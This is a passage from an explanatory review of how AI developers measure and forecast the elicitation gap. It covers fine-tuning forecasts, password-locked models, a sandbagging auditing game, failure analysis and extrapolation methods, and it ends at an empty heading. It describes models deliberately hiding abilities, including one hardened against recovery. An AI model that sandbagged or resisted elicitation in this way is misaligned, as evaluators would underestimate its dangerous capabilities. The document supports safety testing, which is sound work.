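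Irregular suggests another guide to how much to spend, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget rises, then climbs again when the extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless runs. Spending is most efficient at the lowest point, which is useful for judging whether an attack would be profitable. But that point isn't the limit of the model's ability, and a well-funded attacker may spend far beyond it.

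### A plateau applies to one method

A flat curve from single attempts can hide gains from repeated attempts. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within 16,000 tokens when it worked in one long attempt with a limit of 10 million tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total among ten separate attempts and counted a task as passed if any attempt passed, the pass rate rose from 50% to 78%.

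On Humanity's Last Exam, the same change raised the pass rate from 42% to 61%. It added only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks, where the model needs a long run to make progress. Splitting the token budget across separate attempts began to beat a single long attempt at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split.

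In practice, the HealthBench gain depends on someone recognising the best of ten answers. A user with a medical question may not be able to do that, but an attacker who can run an exploit can see whether it works. Feedback also matters within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they weren't.

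In the invented example, the 52% ceiling might be right for the method the team used. But if that method was prompting, the three scores can't be used to predict what fine-tuning would achieve, which could be 55% or 90%. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored far lower in the Standard harness, even at maximum reasoning effort, than in the harness that preserved its reasoning. A plateau is a reason to stop working on that method, but the score reached is only a lower limit on what all methods together could achieve.

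### More fine-tuning examples

On some tasks, prompted models score no better than chance until a certain point in training, and then begin to improve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) call this emergence. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they tried to predict when it would happen from the effect of fine-tuning data, using only checkpoints that still scored at about chance.

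They measured a model's progress by its pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text, so a lower loss means a more capable model. The method works like this:

1. Take a series of checkpoints from one pretraining run and record the loss of each.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of data for the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss than prompted ones, and the more data they get, the earlier in training this happens.
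3. Describe the scores for a given amount of data with a line that stays flat and then bends upwards: score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B. Here L is the loss, E is the loss at which improvement begins, A is the slope after that point and B is the score before it.
4. Describe how the bend moves with the number of examples, D: E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C. The constants k, α and C come from the data, and the researchers fitted the bend and its movement together.
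5. Set D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which prompting alone should begin to work.

Invented numbers can illustrate the last two steps. Suppose improvement begins at a loss of 2.3 with 10,000 examples, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 100. Each tenfold reduction in data lowers this threshold by 0.1, so extending the pattern to a prompt with five examples gives a loss of about 1.97. If the latest checkpoint has a loss of 2.05, prompting shouldn't work yet, but it should start to once training reduces the loss by another 0.08.

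Snell and colleagues fitted their curves to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested the forecasts on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value, their threshold for success. They then removed the later 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table gives the training compute of the first model that had begun to improve, divided by that of the most advanced checkpoint needed for a successful forecast.

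| Benchmark | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

These are the best cases. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly missed, though the ones on either side of it succeeded. The smallest fine-tuning sets, often a few hundred examples, were especially important because they were closest to the prompted condition the team wanted to predict.

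Snell and colleagues also correctly predicted that OpenLLaMA V2, which had different pretraining data from the first version, would begin to improve on MMLU before the first version did. They then made a forecast for APPS, a difficult coding benchmark on which the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to begin improving, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this forecast because no LLaMA 2 model of that size existed.

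A safety team would mainly use the method for early warning. If a short fine-tune already reveals a dangerous skill, the team can use the curve to estimate how much more pretraining it will take before anyone can get the same skill with a prompt. Because the method extrapolates from more elicitation to less, it doesn't estimate what full post-training would draw out of today's checkpoint, which a tester needs to know to measure the elicitation gap. It also doesn't predict how high the score will go, only where improvement begins.

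The tasks were simple by current standards, and for most of them the team had training examples that closely matched the test. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may help less with agent tasks, which combine many skills. The number of examples is also a crude measure of effort, because their quality matters. The ZGCM team, for instance, got better results on difficult reasoning tasks with little more than half as many examples.

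### More computing for tuning

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an open model with a small computing budget and no help from experts or stronger models. The budget was 8 hours on one H100 (a processor used for AI) or the equivalent, costing less than $36. The agent, built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, started with a 58% success rate on 36 school-level hacking challenges.

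Within that budget, the best method had the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt. It raised the success rate from 58% to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 58% came from single attempts while the improved agent could keep trying. Gains were smaller when the agent had only one chance, as it might against a real system that locks accounts after a few failures.

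Most of that improvement came from using the model differently, so it is weak evidence of how scores rise with the computing spent on training. The team also fine-tuned the model on 33 logs of its own successful attempts. Five passes through these logs improved its results on new challenges, whether it had one attempt or several. Ten passes made its answers less varied, and its success rate over many attempts fell. A developer who tested only the ten-pass version might have concluded that fine-tuning was of little use.

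Wei and colleagues' curves flattened as they raised the number of attempts from 1 to 10 and the number of turns from 10 to 30. They recommend that risk assessors raise both until results stop improving, and show that they have done so. This is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough, because in their own results rewriting the instructions beat trying again. They didn't fit a curve to tuning compute or use one to predict held-out results, so we can't tell from their experiment what a larger training budget would achieve.

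### More expert hours

Returns are hardest to plot for expert labour. The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. An hour spent repairing a broken tool might raise a score by 30 points, and the next hundred hours might add nothing. Experts often make progress by finding a new method, so a smooth curve through their early results is little help in predicting later gains.

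None of the available examples gives a series of scores for the same weights as one team's hours accumulate. Examples such as Palisade's five weeks of work on GPT-4o and METR's few days on o1-preview mostly give a starting score and a final one. Teams in Palisade's first competition reported their hours, but they may have used different models.

AISI hopes that elicitation experiments will become a way to forecast capabilities with few resources, and it already asks its researchers to record negative results as well as positive ones. With almost no extra work, a red team could also save its best score each day and note what changed. Before the final week, it could use the earlier scores to predict the final one. After a few projects, the team would know how large its errors usually are and how often a new method had made the forecast worthless.

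## Do elicitation methods recover abilities known to be present?

An effort curve can flatten while much of a model's ability is still undiscovered. In an ordinary model nobody can check, because nobody knows the true ceiling. Researchers get round this by building test models whose ability they have measured and then hidden. These models, called password-locked models, do a task well when the prompt contains a particular password and badly when it doesn't. The researchers then try to reach the password score without using the password. The share recovered is

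(score after elicitation − score before) / (score with the password − score before)

In an invented example, a model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after a short fine-tune. The fine-tune recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the four main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining the bug in a program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Without the password, the models performed like much weaker ones.

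On the three tasks that call for long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Recovering most of it on MMLU took a few hundred. An MMLU answer is a single letter, which gives the model much less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise.

Good demonstrations brought the models close to the scores they reached with the password on every task except explaining mistakes. On that task, the models had learned their best answers through reinforcement learning, and copying reference answers didn't restore that performance. Demonstrations from the strongest version of the model itself mostly removed the shortfall, but someone testing an ordinary checkpoint has no such version to copy.

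Weak demonstrations worked less well. Models tuned on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, outscored it but often stayed far below the password score, however many examples they were tuned on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude when testing it for dangerous capabilities, which they say weakens the conclusions one can draw from those tests.

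For cases where a tester can recognise a good answer but can't supply one, the team tried reinforcement learning, including expert iteration. In each round, the model attempted 640 problems once, and the 64 best answers became its next training examples. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining mistakes, provided the model's initial answers weren't too bad. It worked less well in mathematics, where the weakest starting model almost never produced a correct solution.

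Reinforcement learning depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds. A model that succeeds 10% of the time gets about 64 answers right in a round, enough to fill the training set. At 1% it gets about six right, so the other 58 training examples are wrong answers. At one success in 10,000 attempts, about 94% of rounds contain no correct answer. Starting with a few demonstrations of middling quality often helped, because reinforcement learning then had some successes to build on.

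### A blind test on larger models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by researchers at the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. In the main game, one team prepared five models, two of which had hidden abilities, and another team tried to identify them. The two models with hidden abilities were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct transcript from a stronger Claude model fully recovered the hidden performance of both. For one of them, the researchers only established this after the game.

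The results for that model, Oak, fit poorly with the idea of a known ceiling. On InterCode-CTF, the set of hacking challenges, the password raised its score by 13 points and the fine-tune raised it by about 35. By the formula above, the fine-tune recovered roughly 270% of the hidden ability. The extra 22 points look like an ordinary elicitation gap that had been there all along. Models with nothing hidden sometimes gained too, one of them by 10 points on difficult science questions. So even a method with a 100% recovery rate may leave some capability undiscovered. The team kept whichever training epoch scored best on the test, which would inflate every gain a little.

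For Oak, whose hidden ability was confined to the hacking challenges, the demonstration also had to match the task. Training it on a reasoning task raised its score on that task by 7 points but did not raise its hacking score. Cedar, the other model, had hidden abilities on many tests, and a transcript of a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points.

Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't improve their scores either. Most scores fell, although earlier studies had reported success with this method. Developers commonly test a version of their model that doesn't refuse, but these results suggest that removing refusals may not be enough to recover a model's abilities.

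### Recovery with scarce or weak training data

Taylor and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) as further evidence that a few demonstrations can recover hidden abilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) later tested models of the same design, with results less favourable to fine-tuning. It used two kinds of Mistral model, a standard one and a hardened one meant to resist recovery. The figures are percentages of correct answers, not the share of the hidden ability that was recovered.

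| Method | Standard, base | Standard, instruction-tuned | Hardened, base | Hardened, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Tester writes the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Tuning selected components | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

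On the standard models, both kinds of prompting beat both kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, the reverse of what Taylor and colleagues found. The number and type of examples may explain the difference. Elsewhere in the paper, Niyigaba and colleagues compare sets as small as four and sixteen demonstrations, and their benchmarks are multiple-choice, the format for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues also chose their training settings on separate questions, which is fairer than choosing the best epoch by its test score but gives lower scores.

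No method worked best on every model. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed ordinary models to do badly and then tried to restore their performance on MMLU. Five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's score by 46 points but lowered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's score by 9. Fine-tuning all the weights raised their scores by 36 and 44 points, respectively. A tester who chose one method in advance could have done badly on one of the models.

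Repeated runs of the same fine-tune also gave very different results. Five runs on Qwen3-32B averaged 64%, with a reported spread of plus or minus 19 points. The last method in the table had a spread of only about 1 point. It trains only the attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) whose activity becomes less coordinated when the model underperforms. On the Mistral model, this method did better with four demonstrations than full fine-tuning did with sixteen. With so few examples, a sensible minimum for an ordinary fine-tune is to run it several times and keep the best result.

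There is less evidence about how well elicitation works when training data is unreliable as well as scarce. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests methods that use no labels, or that train on easy problems to improve performance on hard ones. It finds that earlier tests may have been too optimistic because their datasets were idealised. All the methods did worse when the data contained a feature more conspicuous than whether an answer was true, and some did worse when the training set was unbalanced. Combining methods helped only partly. The study didn't use models with hidden abilities, so it gives no recovery rate.

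### Two kinds of upper limit

A developer usually wants to use this evidence to claim an upper limit on what a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two such claims. The first concerns how much people could get out of the model by building scaffolds or fine-tuning it. The second concerns whether some input during use could unlock behaviour that the test didn't show.

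The first claim rests on a comparison of labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors who spend weeks on a model probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse it, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled. This comparison holds only while elicitation methods stay the same. A developer that keeps its weights secure can repeat the test as methods improve, but no red team can try everything the research community might later do with published weights.

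A bigger red team doesn't settle the second claim, because the input that matters may be one nobody thought of. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a natural example, in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Password-locked models test this claim, with the password as the input nobody thought of. They provide much less evidence about the first. Greenblatt and colleagues limit their conclusions to abilities that some prompt could bring out, whereas a thief with the weights can add tools or do a large training run. The elicitation gap includes gains from tools and training, so high recovery rates don't show that the gap is small.

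### Ordinary reasons why fine-tuning fails

Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning supports an upper limit on a model's capability only if three conditions hold. The model must underperform on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, the training signal must penalise underperformance, and the training must remove it. Some researchers worry mainly that a model might deliberately interfere with its own training. Redwood Research also worries about "more boring failures", and the experiments above include examples of most of them.

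One problem is having too few examples. Good demonstrations of a long task take skilled people a lot of time, so a developer may be able to collect only a handful, and those may not cover the ability in question. Suppose a team has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. Improvement on the first five is weak evidence about a test task that resembles none of them, as Oak's results on the hacking challenges illustrate.

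Demonstrations can also show a strategy that is worse than the model's own best one. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. An agent trained to copy the humans might lose a habit that works well for it. Demonstrations from another model carry a similar risk, and Taylor and colleagues warn that they could disrupt a reasoning model's distinctive way of working through a problem.

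Reinforcement learning avoids this, but it needs some successes to reinforce. Redwood Research suggests that a person could propose strategies for the model to try, which would help if the person can think of a good one. The hardest abilities to reach may be those a model never learned directly. For example, a model trained to learn from experience over several days might also be able to do so over a month, even though its developer has no workable way to train it for that long.

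### Does this carry over to a half-trained checkpoint?

None of these studies measured recovery on a half-trained checkpoint, so we can only infer how well the methods would work on one. The most important difference is that the test models already had the full ability. In most cases, Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the model specifically to be good at the task before hiding the ability, and they suspect that this made the ability easier to recover. Even if one demonstration can restore a fully learned skill, it is unlikely to teach a model the rest of a partly learned one.

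Their experiment closest to testing a checkpoint used toy models of 18 million parameters, which learned to apply a series of simple functions to short strings of digits. Recovering the ability took two to four times as much data when it had been hidden from the start of training as when it had been hidden afterwards. That is still a modest amount, but even these models had learned the functions completely.

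Fine-tuning real checkpoints on far more data gave mixed results. Sun and Dredze's fine-tuning revealed a lot of ability on some tasks, while the ZGCM team's revealed no additional ability at the end of general pretraining. Snell and colleagues' curves also imply that a less advanced checkpoint needs more examples before it beats chance. Starting from an early checkpoint is likely to hinder reinforcement learning most, since such a checkpoint may hardly ever succeed at a difficult task.

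Prompted scores can't show whether a failing checkpoint has a finished ability or only the beginnings of one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its fine-tuning data:

excess description length = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. Both are in bits. Suppose two checkpoints start with an error of 2 bits per example and end at 0.1. If one checkpoint's error falls steadily over ten examples, its total is about 10 bits, which looks like drawing out an ability it already had. If the other's falls steadily over 1,000 examples, its total is about 950 bits, which looks more like teaching it a new one. The measure can mislead, because one example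 can convey a whole rule and a model may spend its first few examples just learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues make their case with proofs and toy models.

A checkpoint may be easier to work with than Oak in one respect. A base model's trouble with formats and instructions affects nearly every task, much as Cedar's hidden abilities did, so training on one task may well help on others. This training would recover abilities hidden by that trouble, but it wouldn't complete a skill that pretraining had only partly developed.

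Recovering a complete ability that has been hidden is easier than finding undiscovered abilities in a checkpoint, so a method that fails at the easier task is a poor choice for checkpoints. Even if a method succeeds, a developer who used its recovery rate to correct a checkpoint's score would probably correct it by too little.

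## How can the gap be estimated without paying for the full effort?

A developer with only a low-effort score for a checkpoint can estimate the full-effort score by studying why the checkpoint failed, applying the gap measured in earlier models, fitting curves across many models, extrapolating from rare successes, or relying on forecasters' judgement. Researchers have tested some of these methods, but on easier problems than predicting how capable a checkpoint will be after full post-training.

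### Reading the failures

METR's guidelines for capability elicitation aim to estimate what a moderate amount of extra work would achieve without doing all of it. The tester needs one set of tasks for improving the agent and another for the final test. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and working as an agent, and the best scaffold available.
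2. Run it on the development tasks and work on the most important causes of failure. Continue until the team has tackled every major type, or has dealt with the top five and keeps finding new ones.
3. Run it on the test tasks, read the transcripts and sort the failures.
4. Correct the failures that a little more work would fix, and leave the rest.

METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Examples are a refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. An attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct one. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix for one task might hurt performance on another, as with an agent that checks every step until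 it runs out of tokens. The tester can correct tradeoffs in the final test, or try to fix them during development and accept whatever remains.

The guidelines allow the tester to correct a failure by counting the run as a success, by repairing the mistake and letting the agent continue, or by fixing the cause and running the task again. This choice can change the score a lot. Suppose 20 of 100 runs succeed, 30 fail for spurious reasons, 15 fail because of tradeoffs and 35 fail for real reasons. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives a score of 50%, and counting the tradeoffs too gives 65%. If the tester instead repairs only the spurious failures, and half of those runs then fail for another reason, the score is 35%.

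METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as it expects. It suggests checking the estimate afterwards by asking another team to try to improve the score substantially, and by comparing the projected score with what later agents achieve. In *Resources*, which introduces the guidelines, METR hopes that a small, experienced team could finish the work within a month, but warns that correcting failures may take a lot of labour and that misclassified failures could make the estimate too high or too low.

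For a checkpoint, the bigger problem is that a failure counts as "real" if nobody can see an easy fix. Full post-training can also improve a model's reasoning, so it may fix failures that the tester counted as real and left uncorrected. A base model that garbles its third command may never reach the difficult part of the task, so its transcript shows little about whether it could have done that part. Failure analysis therefore works better on a model that has already had substantial post-training, such as o1. METR judged that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious.

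### Borrowing the gap from earlier models

If a developer has already tested earlier models with both cheap and full-effort elicitation, it can add the average gap between the two scores to the new checkpoint's score from cheap elicitation. METR suggests using its GPT-4 measurements in a similar way, to estimate very roughly how a model would perform after more elicitation, though its choice of tasks may have exaggerated the gain it measured.

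Suppose three earlier models had gaps of 0.9, 1.3 and 1.1 in log-odds, and a new checkpoint scores 20% on the cheap test. The calculation goes like this:

1. The average gap is 1.1.
2. A score of 20% is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 in log-odds. Adding 1.1 gives −0.29, which converts back to 43%. This is the central estimate.
3. The gaps differ from their average by −0.2, 0.2 and 0, so their standard deviation is √((0.04 + 0.04 + 0)/2) = 0.2.
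4. A 95% prediction interval extends t · s · √(1 + 1/n) on either side of the average, where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of earlier models. For three models t is 4.30, so the distance is 4.30 × 0.2 × √(4/3) = 0.99.
5. The new gap could therefore be anywhere from 0.11 to 2.09. Adding these to −1.39 and converting back gives a full-effort score between about 22% and 67%.

Under the square root, the 1 accounts for how far the new checkpoint may fall from the average, and the 1/n accounts for error in the average itself. The value of t is large because the spread is estimated from so few models. Three gaps can easily be similar by chance even if the population varies much more. Here, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.10 to 1.26. A developer who used the familiar multiplier of 1.96 with the measured spread would report 34% to 53%, which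 is far too narrow.

More models would help, as the table shows. It assumes that their gaps had the same average and standard deviation.

| Earlier models | Distance from the average gap, in log-odds | Interval for the full-effort score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 22% to 67% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 29% to 58% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 32% to 55% |

Even these intervals assume that the new gap comes from the same population as the old ones, with roughly normal variation, and that the earlier tests were about as large as the new one. Real gaps can vary much more than the invented ones. For example, ZGCM-1's gaps of 1.2 on coding and 2.5 on mathematics would raise a score of 20% to 45% and 75%, respectively. Qi and colleagues' results also suggest using gaps only from models pretrained on a similar data mixture.

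The method also fails completely if the cheap test's score is 0%, as it was for most of the base models that Yu and colleagues tested on software bugs. A developer in that position needs easier tasks or a better cheap test before it can apply a gap measured elsewhere.

### Letting the gap depend on the model

A constant gap is a poor assumption if stronger models gain more from elicitation. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed a method that can allow for this. They collected standard benchmark results for 77 base models from 21 families, then used principal component analysis to summarise each model's many related scores with a few numbers. Three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores. The most important one, roughly a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80% by itself.

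They then predict a model's score on another task from those numbers:

score ≈ σ(β · S + α)

Here S is the model's set of three numbers, β and α are constants fitted to the data, and σ converts log-odds into a score. To predict the effect of an elicitation technique, they fit one curve to scores without the technique and another to scores with it. The predicted gap, in log-odds, is

(β₂ − β₁) · S + (α₂ − α₁)

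If β is the same for both curves, this reduces to the constant gap of the previous method. Otherwise, the gap changes with the model's ability. Suppose ability is a single number S, the cheap test's curve is 0.8S − 3 in log-odds, and the full-effort curve is 1.1S − 2.5. A model with S = 1 would score 10% on the cheap test and 20% with full effort, a gap of 0.8 in log-odds. A model with S = 3 would score 35% and 69%, a gap of 1.4. A developer who applied the weaker model's gap to the stronger model would predict a full-effort score of 55% instead of 69%.

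Ruan and colleagues tested their method by fitting the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicting the scores of 30 models trained with more. On school mathematics, they accurately predicted the results of ordinary prompting, chain-of-thought prompting, and sampling five chains of thought and combining the answers. They also published predictions for future models in May 2024 and checked them against 20 new models that September. Their forecasts held up on several tasks where abilities had seemed to appear suddenly. They predicted agent scores well too, but tested those predictions only on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one benchmark and on GPT-4 for another.

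These results are encouraging, but they concern prompting techniques rather than full post-training. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, but putting even 12 models through full post-training would be a major project. Each curve has at least four constants to fit, so three earlier models are too few. A mid-run checkpoint may also not follow curves fitted to finished models, because an unfinished learning-rate schedule can affect its benchmark scores differently from its response to fine-tuning.

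### Forecasts for weak and strong elicitation

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) makes separate forecasts for agents with low and high elicitation. The low forecast uses tests of 17 models in one simple scaffold with a shell, a Python tool and a file editor. The high forecast adds the best publicly reported results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, a gap of 1.2 in log-odds.

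Their method uses a straight line to predict the best models' Elo rating from release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that rating. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. They tested the method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones on six benchmarks, with 38 models in all. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release date. But the benchmarks were mostly questions and short problems rather than agent tasks, and some test periods lasted only two months.

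The table shows their forecasts for January 2026.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 1.7 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% | 0.5 |

Pimpale and colleagues think the difference between the two forecasts is smaller on Cybench because people had put much less work into getting good results on it, so the smaller difference doesn't show that models have less undiscovered ability in hacking than in programming. The difference is also only a rough measure of the elicitation gap, because they fitted the high forecast to all the data, including their own scores from the simple scaffold.

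Scores that Yu and colleagues collected in 2026 allow a rough check of the SWE-bench Verified forecasts. The best released model in their comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved 80.6%, much closer to the high forecast of 87% than to the low forecast of 54%. This doesn't show that 87% was too high, because a better model may have been available and the dates don't match exactly. But 54% does look too low for the best models in the world, since Qin and colleagues got 49% from the post-trained Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, in an ordinary scaffold.

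The forecast probably went wrong partly because post-training changed. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted it mostly to models from before the spread of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. They warned that the forecast might be too conservative for that reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later found that, across three measures of progress, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. A developer who had used gaps measured on older models would have had the same problem.

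The difference between simple and elaborate scaffolds may also have shrunk. When it tested newer models, METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own plainer scaffolds. A forecast that assumes scaffolding will keep adding 33 points could therefore overstate how much a specialist can improve a model that already works well as an agent.

Neither forecast applies directly to a checkpoint, which has no public release date or Elo rating. A developer could use the checkpoint's own benchmark results instead, but would still need results from the full effort on comparable models.

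### Extrapolating from rare successes

Some checkpoints almost always fail but have a small chance of success on a few prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such prompts to predict how well the best prompt in a much larger collection would work. They developed the method to forecast harmful behaviour after release, when users might send billions of requests.

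One method estimates p, the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour, for each prompt in a collection. It converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), takes the ten highest scores, and fits a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger collections. A straight line here means that −ln p for the most effective prompts falls as a power of the number of prompts.

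Suppose the best prompt in 100 typically works 0.1% of the time and the best in 1,000 works 1% of the time. Then −ln p, where p is the success rate, has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 should work about 5% of the time and the best in 100,000 about 13%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base versions, with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests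 rather than only those with the highest probabilities.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific answer, which can be calculated without repeated sampling. A smaller experiment counted any reply that contained a keyword for the substance. When none of the first 100 requests worked at least half the time, the method was right 75% of the time about whether any request in the larger collection would.

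A tester could use the same calculation for capability by trying many prompts or hints and counting correct solutions instead of harmful replies. However, the calculation assumes that the larger collection of prompts resembles the smaller one, so it would miss an attacker who learns from failures and writes better prompts. It also doesn't account for more training, so even an accurate forecast for 100,000 prompts may be well below what full post-training would achieve.

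### Forecasts of future post-training

A stolen checkpoint can also benefit from techniques that nobody has invented yet. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, written as part of risk-assessment work at SaferAI, Eli Lifland, Joel Becker and Simeon Campos tried to estimate how quickly such gains build up. Their unit was the compute-equivalent gain proposed by Davidson and colleagues.

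They began with published results and reduced many of the gains, because researchers tend to report a technique on tasks that suit it. For example, they estimated that WebGPT's gain was about 20-fold for answering questions but only 8-fold for an average task. They then decided how well techniques combine. Within each category, such as tools or scaffolds, they multiplied the existing total by the new gain raised to a power between 0 and 1, using a low power for techniques that do similar things. They combined the categories in much the same way, starting with the largest gain.

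The combined gain depends heavily on the power chosen. If one category provides a 100-fold gain and another a 10-fold gain, a power of 0.6 gives a combined gain of 100 × 10^0.6, or about 400-fold. A power of 0.3 gives about 200-fold, and a power of 0.8 gives about 630-fold. Lifland, Becker and Campos chose 0.6 mostly by judgement, which gave a trend of about a tenfold gain per year. Other powers they considered defensible gave 4-fold to 40-fold per year, which would compound to 16-fold to 1,600-fold over two years.

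They ask readers not to take the central figure too seriously. They had expected two scaffolding techniques, ReAct and LATS, to combine badly, but on one set of questions the combined gain was nearly the product of the two separate gains. They also note that a huge compute-equivalent gain may just mean that extra training compute does little for the task, and that the gain could be infinite if more compute made performance worse. Nobody has compared their trend with later results for a fixed model, so it can't be used to correct a current score and is best treated as a reason to keep retesting old weights as methods improve.

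### How an uncorrected gap delays the alarm

A developer who doesn't correct for the gap will usually underestimate the danger and notice it late. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes this with a simple mathematical model. In the model, each AI system has a true level of danger, and the estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k, the estimate averages about 1/k below the true level. More sensitive tests reduce this shortfall, but a longer series of tests with the same sensitivity doesn't.

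In one of their examples, danger runs from 0 to 10, rises by one unit per time step and becomes unacceptable at 5. With sensitive tests, developers detect the crossing after an average of 0.5 time steps. With tests a quarter as sensitive, the average delay is 1.5 steps, and there is almost a 10% chance of never detecting the crossing. If test sensitivity collapses above level 6, the chance of never detecting it rises to about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the worse ones. The average delays exclude cases where developers never detect the crossing.

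These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues explain that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to infer, and they assume no false alarms. They don't model elicitation separately, but a persistent elicitation gap has a similar effect, because it makes a system that could do a dangerous task fail the test.

The delay is easy to calculate if the gap is constant. Take the invented checkpoint, with a cheap score of 20% and a gap of 1.1, and suppose its developer considers a full-effort score of 50% dangerous. If later checkpoints improve by 0.2 in log-odds each month, the full-effort score will reach 50% in about a month and a half, while the cheap score will take almost seven months. A developer who waits for the cheap score to reach 50% will therefore be 1.1/0.2, or 5.5, months late. The developer can't detect this delay from a graph of cheap scores, because a constant gap shifts the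 curve without changing its slope.

Bova and colleagues recommend developing new tests near the danger threshold and recording in advance what results to expect if current estimates are accurate and what to expect if they are biased. A developer could apply the same idea to elicitation.

### A study that would measure the gap

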